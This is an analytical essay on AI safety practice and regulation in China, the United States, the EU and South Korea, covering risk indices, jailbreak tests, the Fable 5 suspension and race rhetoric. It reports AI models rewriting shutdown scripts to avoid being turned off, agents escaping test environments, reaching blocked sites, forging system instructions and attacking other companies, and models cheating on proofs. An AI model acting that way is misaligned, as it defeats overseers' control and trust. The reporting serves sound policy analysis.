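Testing models avoids some problems of grading documents, because testers can give every model the same questions even if its developer has published nothing. Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, runs a monitoring platform that does this for models from both countries. The platform's risk index combines a model's dangerous abilities with how safely it behaves. According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, the highest risk score for any model rose over a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

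In Concordia AI's monitoring, the GPT and Claude families stayed at low risk throughout. Risk from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models rose early and then fell, while risk from Grok was rising. These results agree with the Future of Life Institute's on the best American developers and on xAI, although the methods differ. They also suggest that Chinese developers can improve quickly. Concordia AI has no obvious reason to flatter American companies, which makes its finding about GPT and Claude more credible.

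More recent updates are less encouraging about models in general. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that risk scores had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI launched a new version of its platform in July, so the August scores may not be directly comparable with earlier ones.

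A commercial comparison of somewhat older models found very large differences among Chinese developers. Holistic AI, which sells AI governance services, measured how often models responded safely and how often they resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* gives the results:

| Model | Safe responses | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|
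| Claude 4.5 | Over 99% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2 (Thinking) | Over 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | Over 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen3 VL 32B | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K2 | 81% | 42% |
| Qwen QwQ 32B | 87% | 32% |

Alibaba's two Qwen models resisted 84% and 32% of jailbreaks, so even a single company can be inconsistent. The two American models come from developers with good reputations for safety, and including Grok might have shown a similar spread in the United States.

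Jailbreak scores like these depend on how hard the tester tries. In December 2025, staff at the China Media Project took about five minutes to get DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max to give instructions for making explosives and poisons. They used a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier but no longer did. The UK's AI Security Institute has found that experts need up to seven hours to jailbreak some models, which it did not name. The China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek's own technical papers reported that jailbreaks succeeded up to three times as often on its model as on comparable ones from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI.

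In July 2026 the same British institute published tests of DeepSeek's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. According to a summary in *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), users could get around a refusal just by asking again. This weakness showed up in testing, so it is hard to blame on foreign reviewers overlooking a document in Chinese.

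In China, the government-linked institute CAICT, which also follows up on the Chinese industry pledge, runs a programme of safety assessments. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, companies register their models, CAICT tests them in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publicises the results. One test covers the safety of models that write code. The programme gives Chinese companies a reason to submit to outside testing, but registration is voluntary, so the results may be a poor guide to models that aren't registered. Unlike Concordia AI's assessments, CAICT's don't compare Chinese models with American ones.

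### The DeepSeek assessment

DeepSeek paid for the most detailed recent test of a Chinese model, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The assessment, published on 26 November, covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. It compares the model with its predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and had no right to review or veto the findings.

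Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's model was less capable than the strongest open and closed models in all five areas. The model could help someone find and exploit weaknesses in software but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human experts or other human baselines on some biology tests and might help novices solve certain laboratory problems. It showed only a limited ability to copy or improve itself.

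The model's behaviour was more worrying than its abilities. In tests without extra guardrails (software around the model that blocks dangerous requests or responses), it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases to avoid being turned off. Adding guardrails cut this to 12%. When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's answers, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points. With guardrails, it was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models and much safer than its predecessor.

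The shutdown results should be read with some caution because the model often seemed to know that it was being tested, and it might behave better or worse outside a test. Concordia AI also worked only through the model's online interface, without access to DeepSeek's training data or internal records. By comparison, METR's researchers at Anthropic can examine internal data and interview staff.

The assessment also seems to have come late. The number in the model's name suggests a version from 13 August, more than three months earlier. A test published that late can improve the next model but can't stop a dangerous one from being released. By contrast, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before deployment. But American practice has a similar gap before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had finished testing only after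 its own staff had been using a model widely for some time. A model that is good at hacking or AI research can do damage during that period, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

No company in the July index ran a controlled trial on its flagship model to measure how much it would help people do harm, and almost none had a truly independent review of its evaluations. Countries therefore hardly differed on these two points.

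### What changed in the autumn

The DeepSeek assessment was one of several steps that Chinese developers took after the institute stopped collecting evidence. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and 15 September 2026, which found that developers had published a safety report with only 3.6% of them, or about 31. Thorbecke presents this as evidence about Chinese companies but gives no American figure. Most of those models can't have been near the frontier, and a count that included every small American model would probably also show a low percentage. A comparison of flagship models would be fairer, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind regularly publish safety tests for theirs.

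Tencent released Hy4, its latest model, on 4 November. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company trained the model to find and repair software flaws but left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. Tencent promised to publish the weights later, together with a report on its safety testing. Thorbecke notes that the report runs to 81 pages and is the first from a major Chinese AI company to include outside evaluations of frontier risks. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights in stages, and Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its new flagship closed.

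Moonshot also removed dangerous cyber data when it trained its new model in October. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that the model nevertheless came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark. A model that is good at programming can evidently learn a lot about hacking without being trained on that data. Removing the data is evidence that Moonshot takes the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that the precaution worked.

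These steps would raise the Chinese scores if the institute repeated its index today, though probably not to the American level. If all three Chinese companies had received Meta's D+ for risk assessment instead of an F, their average would be about 0.2 higher, at around 0.95, still little more than half the American average. To reach the American level, they would also have to publish frameworks, set up ways for employees to report problems, and say who can stop a release.

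### Why practices differ

Lower revenue is one plausible cause. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so on average each Chinese company earns about a thirtieth as much as each American one. A testing programme that costs the same for both would take up about thirty times as large a share of the Chinese company's revenue.

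The chip shortage that Asia Society's researchers heard about in Shanghai could also partly explain the F grades in risk assessment, though not the low governance grades. But Concordia AI's DeepSeek assessment, which has five authors, shows that a developer can get substantial outside testing by letting a small research group use its model.

Differences in wealth do not explain the American scores well. Meta and xAI have far more compute than any Chinese developer, and xAI's parent company owns the largest data centre in the world, yet Meta scored half as much as Anthropic and xAI about a quarter as much. Size does not explain the Chinese scores either, since Alibaba is far larger than Z.ai, a start-up, but their scores differed by only a hundredth of a point. Resources limit what a company can do for safety, but above some level its managers' choices seem to matter more.

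Open weights change which precautions are useful. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block an account or repair a safeguard after release. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the guardrails, and nobody can recall it. Removing the guardrails could raise the share of test cases in which DeepSeek's model resists shutdown from 12% to 40%. Open-weight developers therefore have more reason to test before release. But open weights also make it easier for others to find problems. Thorbecke reports that a Shanghai safety laboratory with links to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found early signs of abilities that could lead to a loss of human control. Outsiders can do much of this work on a closed model only if the developer gives them access.

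The law also directs Chinese companies towards other dangers. In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment explains that developers must run and submit a large set of tests, which takes many staff hours. The overwhelming majority of that work concerns political content and social issues. This fits Asia Society's finding in Shanghai that leading Chinese developers mostly treat safety as compliance. A company can diligently meet its regulator's requirements while doing almost nothing about biological weapons or loss of control.

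The experts on the July index made a related criticism of Z.ai and Alibaba, whose grades they thought owed more to Chinese regulation than to the companies' own initiative. That is a fair criticism of the companies, but a comparison of countries should probably count the precautions anyway, since those a company takes reluctantly may protect people as well as voluntary ones. Sheehan adds that Chinese regulators have already built much of the system they would need to deal with models that can carry out cyberattacks. If they added such dangers to the required tests, developers used to complying might change their practices quickly.

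### Secrecy and bias in the scores

The remaining explanation is that Chinese developers do more than they tell outsiders. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor safety, and that it must assume companies' reports are true. A Chinese company that sends a regulator detailed test results may get less credit than an American one that posts a summary on its website. Companies also earn credit for some distinctly Western habits, such as publishing a safety framework and answering the institute's survey.

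The institute tried to reduce this bias. It gave the seven experts a description of Chinese law in each area, and one of them, Yi Zeng, directs an AI safety institute in Beijing. The survey may also have had little effect on the scores. Z.ai answered it and Alibaba did not, but their scores are almost identical. Chinese companies were not the only ones that didn't answer, since xAI, an American company, didn't either.

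The institute's own position could also bias its grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks. That could lead it to choose standards that every company fails, but it is not clear why it would favour American companies over Chinese ones. In existential safety, where its views are strongest, the highest grade it gave an American company was a D+.

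A developer can disclose more about its models' misbehaviour than a competitor does and still have a model that is easier to jailbreak. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* compared what Chinese developers had published about agents that misbehaved during training. DeepSeek was the most open, reporting that a model had reached the code-sharing site GitHub after being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. MiniMax was the least open. It discussed how its models cheated on mathematical proofs but not whether they had tried to leave their test environments. Yet MiniMax's model resisted every jailbreak in Holistic AI's tests, and DeepSeek's did not.

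Government control makes Chinese disclosure less dependable even when a company is willing to disclose. Z.ai built a public list of software flaws found by GLM-5.3. Z.ai said the list contained only flaws already public, but it later removed the list and announced that future findings would appear in state databases. Companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but the rules do not require them to tell the public.

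American openness is less voluntary than it can seem. Hugging Face told the public about the attack on its systems before OpenAI published its own account, so OpenAI could not have kept the incident secret for long. In China, the victim as well as the developer might report only to the authorities. Chinese companies do sometimes disclose incidents publicly. In October, after researchers linked agents on Tencent's cloud service to requests for information from Alibaba's map service, Tencent disclosed that agents it was using to test other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it had not intended.

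Colville found no Chinese technical paper that described an agent breaking out of a properly secured test environment or attacking another company. The absence of a public Chinese incident is weak evidence that Chinese developers control their agents better. Such an incident may never have happened during their training, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though OpenAI has more money, more safety staff and closer outside scrutiny than most Chinese developers. Alibaba's own researchers also found that both GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 tried to leave their test environments to look for answers.

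## What governments require of developers

A government may be able to force a developer to slow down even if the developer would never choose to. Chinese, American and European authorities can each keep a model off the market in some circumstances. None of them has a law designed to slow the training of more capable models, so using these powers usually does no more than delay a release.

### Chinese rules on public launches

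China checks models earliest. Under rules on generative AI in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion must assess its security and register with the internet regulator, the CAC, before launch. Officials examine the company's test results, put their own questions to the model and can send the application back. They can also suspend a service after launch. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) calls this process a release gate.

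China's review of AI models mostly checks political and social content. Companies test their models against a national standard that lists 31 risks. These include inciting subversion, discriminating and infringing copyright, but not helping to make a biological weapon or escaping human control. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of the questions it should answer. The latter include some about China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by refusing every political question.

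Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. These rules address deception and rumours, not dangerous capabilities. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that the CAC has sanctioned apps including ByteDance's Jianying and Jimeng AI for labelling violations.

Incident-reporting rules come closer to addressing the concerns of people who want a slowdown. Since November 2025, companies have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within four hours, or one hour if critical infrastructure is involved. A company would probably have to report an agent that broke into another company's systems, but probably not a model that tried and failed to get out of its test environment, because the rules concern damage to networks and data.

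The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is the first version to mention AI. Its new article on AI commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision, but gives developers no specific duties. The revision also raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million.

The ethics review measures that ten government bodies issued on 2 April 2026 could affect development itself. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects before they proceed. Outside experts must also review certain high-risk projects. The draft asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that exception. The draft's high-risk list covered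 systems that can mobilise public opinion, systems that strongly influence people's emotions or health, and highly autonomous systems that make decisions where safety is at stake. Only the last of these is closely related to loss of control. A company's own committee also usually does the first review, and it is unlikely to cancel the company's most important training run.

Loss of control appears more clearly in newer measures, most of which are less binding. In a May policy on AI agents, three agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Officials are also drafting a compulsory national safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI said would be the world's first.

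In February the government-linked tester CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. But AI Safety in China noted that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes another state-led benchmark, started in July, that deals with data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

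In November, Chinese officials described plans for safety standards covering development through deployment, and for legislation on data, algorithms and computing power, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). They gave no timetable. A law covering computing power could eventually let Beijing limit training, which registration does not let it do.

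### State laws and federal promises in the United States

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models, so the clearest American duties come from states. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

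Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, though some cases of a model deceiving its developer also count. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so the law may not have required OpenAI to report it.

SB 53 lets California enforce safety frameworks that were previously voluntary, but each company still writes its own framework and may weaken it if it publishes its reasons. This gives companies some incentive to promise less. The state cannot stop a release, and it can fine a company at most $1 million per violation, a small fraction of the $25 million a year that Scott Alexander allowed for a large company's safety testing.

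New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban was the only part of the bill that could have kept a model off the market, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated its removal.

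The White House would prefer that states not regulate AI at all. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His June 2026 order on testing frontier models followed from the same approach (Lathrop GPM, *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*, 2026).

Under the June order, developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to its text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). An earlier draft had allowed 90 days of government access, and some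 in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House said on 3 August it had finished the voluntary framework, but did not publish it or say when companies would start using it. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

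On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a one-page accord at the White House. They promised internal controls during training and deployment, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the results. The accord has no formal enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). At a meeting in December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission is separately investigating several AI companies under consumer protection law, which could punish conduct after the fact.

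The US government also has little capacity to test models. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the Commerce Department's testing centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its results. The centre and two security agencies have issued ten practices, also voluntary, for handling agents that escape their controls during training, including confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work.

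### The suspension of Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order that ruled out licensing, his Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and had given Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the department sent Anthropic a letter forbidding any foreign national anywhere, including the company's foreign employees, to access either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

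Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases. Anthropic later tested the same tasks on other models and found that several weaker ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities and could write the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, foreigners could already get from a Chinese model nearly everything the directive kept from them.

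The legal basis was export control. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One was a 2018 law that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule that lets officials tell a company that it needs a licence because a product might reach foreign military intelligence. Commerce had often used private letters of this kind to control sales of chipmaking equipment. Using one to control a model was new in several ways:

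- Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.
- In three published opinions it had said that using software remotely, without receiving the technology behind it, was not an export.
- The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to every foreigner in the world.

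Within two weeks of the suspension, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the order (The Next Web, 2026). The government withdrew the order before having to defend it at length.

On 26 June, Commerce allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers got Fable 5 back the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also refused more harmless coding requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the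 Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Licensing systems provide this kind of approval, although the June order had said there would be no licensing system.

The US government thus took a leading American model off the market for 18 days, even though it rejects slowdowns in principle and China took no matching step. It did so to prevent foreigners from gaining the ability to carry out cyberattacks, an aim that supporters of racing share. It did not try to slow the development of the next model, though barring Anthropic's foreign employees must have inconvenienced the people building it. The episode is good evidence that the government will delay a release for security reasons, but very little evidence that it would accept slower progress.

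The threat of another letter may also pressure developers to accept voluntary arrangements. On the day Commerce partly restored Mythos 5, another American developer said it would first release its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) argues that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have to rely on private orders aimed at individual companies. It adds that some people suspected the government of singling Anthropic out, because the Department of War had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

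### European powers and Korean duties

The European Union's AI Act requires every company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the act generally identifies as those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also evaluate the models, protect them against theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Systemic risks include chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

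Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model, including its source code, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). For Google's parent company, Alphabet, that would be more than €9 billion. But developers do not need the Commission's permission to launch a model, and the Commission is short of people. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

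The Commission first sent dozens of companies requests for information, which it announced on 1 September. In October it asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests in the summer. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to the Euronews report described by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

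On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies that month, or possibly in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing their replies. The main legal difficulty is that the AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk. If that view does not prevail, the act will place few limits on a model before its release and would do little to slow development inside a company.

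A strict law has not made Europe's leading developer, Mistral, careful. Mistral got the lowest score in the July safety index, though the index used evidence from before the Commission could enforce the act, so enforcement may yet change Mistral's behaviour. Mistral could also have sent the AI Office a safety framework without publishing it, since the European code does not always require companies to publish the whole document. The act also applies to American and Chinese companies that offer models in Europe. Comparing Mistral under European law with Anthropic under American law is misleading because Anthropic is subject to both.

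South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to report to the science ministry. The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but the largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

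### The powers compared

| Place | What triggers the duties | Who tests | Power to block a model | Largest penalty | Models used only inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Launching a public service in mainland China | The company, with checks by officials | Yes, before and after launch | Suspension of the service; fines up to 10 million yuan | Registration doesn't apply; ethics review does |
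| United States, federal | A voluntary offer of access, or an export order | The government, if the company agrees | Yes, through export law, on disputed grounds | Fines, and prison for wilful export violations | An export order can bar foreign employees |
| California, and New York from 2027 | More than 10^26 operations, with fuller duties for large companies | The company | No | $1 million per violation; $3 million for repeats in New York | Yes, through the company's own framework |
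| European Union | Putting a model on the EU market | The company; the AI Office may also evaluate | Yes, usually after release | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Disputed |
| South Korea | At least 10^26 operations, for safety duties | The company | The ministry can order a violation to stop | 30 million won | Probably not |

The governments with the most power over a model's release have the least power over what happens before it. California has the clearest rules on internal models, but it can impose only small fines and cannot order a developer to stop. This gap is serious for loss-of-control risks because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before the public had access to the model.

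### Whether Beijing could order a slowdown

The Chinese government could probably delay launches more easily than the US government or the EU. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) already examines every major public chatbot, so it could add a test for dangerous capabilities or take longer to review applications. In 2023, Chinese companies waited months for its rules. A Chinese developer is also unlikely to succeed in suing the regulator, whereas the American order over Fable 5 was challenged in court within two weeks.

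Slowing development would be harder. Registration applies to public services in mainland China, so it does not stop a company from training a better model or using it privately. It also works poorly for open-weight models, which foreigners can download and run without using a Chinese service. To slow development, Chinese officials would need to limit chips, data centres or training runs. They have a lot of influence over these at home, but much less over the foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent American chips.

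In October China's commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of core technology for models that have at least 2 trillion parameters and were trained on sensitive data, and for models that rank among the world's ten best on certain measures. Running such a model abroad would count as an export, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that companies must already register such exports while the government settles the final list. But the proposal exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises easier licensing for other open-source exports, and complying with it would not require Chinese developers to slow their training.

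Beijing's power to halt a launch is little evidence of whether it wants slower progress. Recent rule-making suggests that officials try hard not to burden the industry. When they finished a regulation on AI companions in April, they narrowed its scope and softened several duties that companies would have found hard to meet, while strengthening protection for children. Three groups of legal scholars have drafted a general AI law, and two of them have written about extreme risks. But articles in state media argued in April that conditions were not yet right for such a law and that it would be too rigid. The planned standards on loss of control suggest more willingness to restrain the industry, though officials could write them to make AI agents more reliable and so speed up their adoption.

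The claim that Chinese developers would never slow down is a prediction about the Chinese government as much as about DeepSeek or Alibaba. If Beijing decided that frontier AI threatened the Party's control, it could stop launches within days and would face less public resistance than an American president would. It could also use that authority to make companies pool their chips and develop AI faster.

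## How beliefs about a foreign rival form, and how often they have been right

People who work on AI often assume, without arguing for it, that China will not slow down. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with Brian Tse of Concordia AI, the host recalls a conference in Berkeley where many discussions explicitly made this assumption, including some with technical staff at frontier developers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, calls that assumption "complete BS".

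The related belief that China is catching up or already winning has persisted despite years of measurements that put Chinese models several months behind. Qian tries to explain why in her December analysis. She thinks people in Washington judge the race less by the measured gap than by six other impressions, which she collectively calls "but China". Three are about the inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data), and three are about what happens after a model is built (commercial success, the use of open-weight models, and the spread of AI through the economy). In her view, people who hold these impressions tend to mistake Chinese plans for achievements and to treat a few striking examples as representative.

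### The six impressions

Those who worry about a brain drain to China point to prominent researchers who have returned from the United States, such as Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist. Qian replies that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. Her figures don't cover younger researchers who never left China, and DeepSeek's success suggests that some of them are very good. But she is asking only whether a brain drain could change who leads during a slowdown of a year or two, and that seems unlikely.

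China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian answers that China generates less per person, that industry uses almost two-thirds of its power, and that electricity doesn't help without advanced chips and memory. Her point about supply per person is weak, since a government that wants data centres can give them priority over other users. Her point about chips is much stronger, and it will hold as long as China is short of chips.

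Qian says Chinese and American developers pretrain on much the same, mostly Western, internet data, which counts against the worry that Chinese surveillance produces training data nobody else has. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and platforms such as WeChat block other companies' crawlers. Pretraining also matters less than it did, now that American developers spend most of their compute on later stages of training. Those stages need specialised data that surveillance footage cannot easily supply, and the Chinese industry that makes such data is at a very early stage compared with the American one.

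The impressions about use support a different argument: if the United States is good at frontier models and China is good at everything that comes afterwards, the United States would lose its only advantage by slowing down. These impressions have real successes behind them. According to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. That month, 63% of new fine-tuned models on the site (existing models trained further for a particular purpose) were based on Chinese ones. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American strategy of betting on frontier models could be losing ground to China's cheaper open-weight models.

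But downloads measure popularity, and a free model can be popular without being the best. According to the podcast summary site Stellar Moments, Zhipu founder Tang Jie told an industry summit that open releases let Chinese companies score well and "make ourselves feel good" while the gap with the closed American models was growing. Yet *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) reports a June poll in which many people thought Chinese models were outpacing American ones.

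### What benchmarks may miss

Qian's critics could accept all her figures and still say that she is measuring the wrong thing. In January, before her analysis appeared, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) argued in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* that a country gains more from using AI widely than from having a slightly better model. China has more industrial robots in use than the rest of the world combined, 18 fully automated port terminals with 27 more under construction, and about 105 million manufacturing workers to America's 13 million. In 2024 its electricity demand grew by about 600 terawatt-hours, compared with 130 in the United States. If China gets enough chips, it could probably build data centres faster than anyone else.

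Manufacturing could also turn into military strength. According to an Economist article that Minval Politika republished in Russian, China accounts for about a third of world manufacturing and America for 15%, and China makes more than 80% of the world's humanoid robots. When Beijing withheld rare-earth magnets in 2025, some American production lines stopped and Trump backed down over tariffs. If future wars depend on how many drones and robots each side can build, a seven-month American lead in AI models matters less than it seems.

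This is a good reason to worry about China but a poor reason to reject a slowdown, because training the next model sooner would not give the United States more factories or magnets. Klaassen and McDonald say that models close to the frontier are good enough for most industrial uses. They also think that Western countries are slow to adopt AI partly because people distrust it, and they recommend rigorous outside testing to build trust. A supporter of racing would have to argue that better models can soon make up for weaker industry. That argument may hold for cyberattacks, which don't require factories.

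### A lead that is never long enough

Qian's most important point is that nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. Without a number, officials can treat almost any news about China as a reason to go faster. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks said it showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to repeal Joe Biden's rules on AI. The advice was still the same in June 2026, when the news was better for the United States. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) plays a clip of Bessent saying that China was "trailing substantially" and that the United States wanted to keep its lead, followed by Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the country could not lose the AI arms race.

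Each statement is reasonable by itself, but together they suggest that the conclusion depends little on the size of the gap. Qian calls this more a psychological problem than a capability problem, and she expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

An official could answer her by naming a threshold in advance, such as accepting limits on development whenever independent estimates put the lead above nine months. The right number might be large, and it would depend on how quickly a country could turn a better model into military or economic power, which no benchmark measures. But someone who refuses to give any number is no longer arguing about the lead.

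### Who gains from the belief

Some of the people who promote the race argument profit from it. Transformer traces how American companies have used it in Washington, where Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Transformer reported this year that the Chinese government had still made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place, which such a project would require.

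People have since used the argument for many other purposes. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". The day after Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement saying that America must win the AI war. Scale AI had already won a $249 million defence contract. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan, and gave it as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data.

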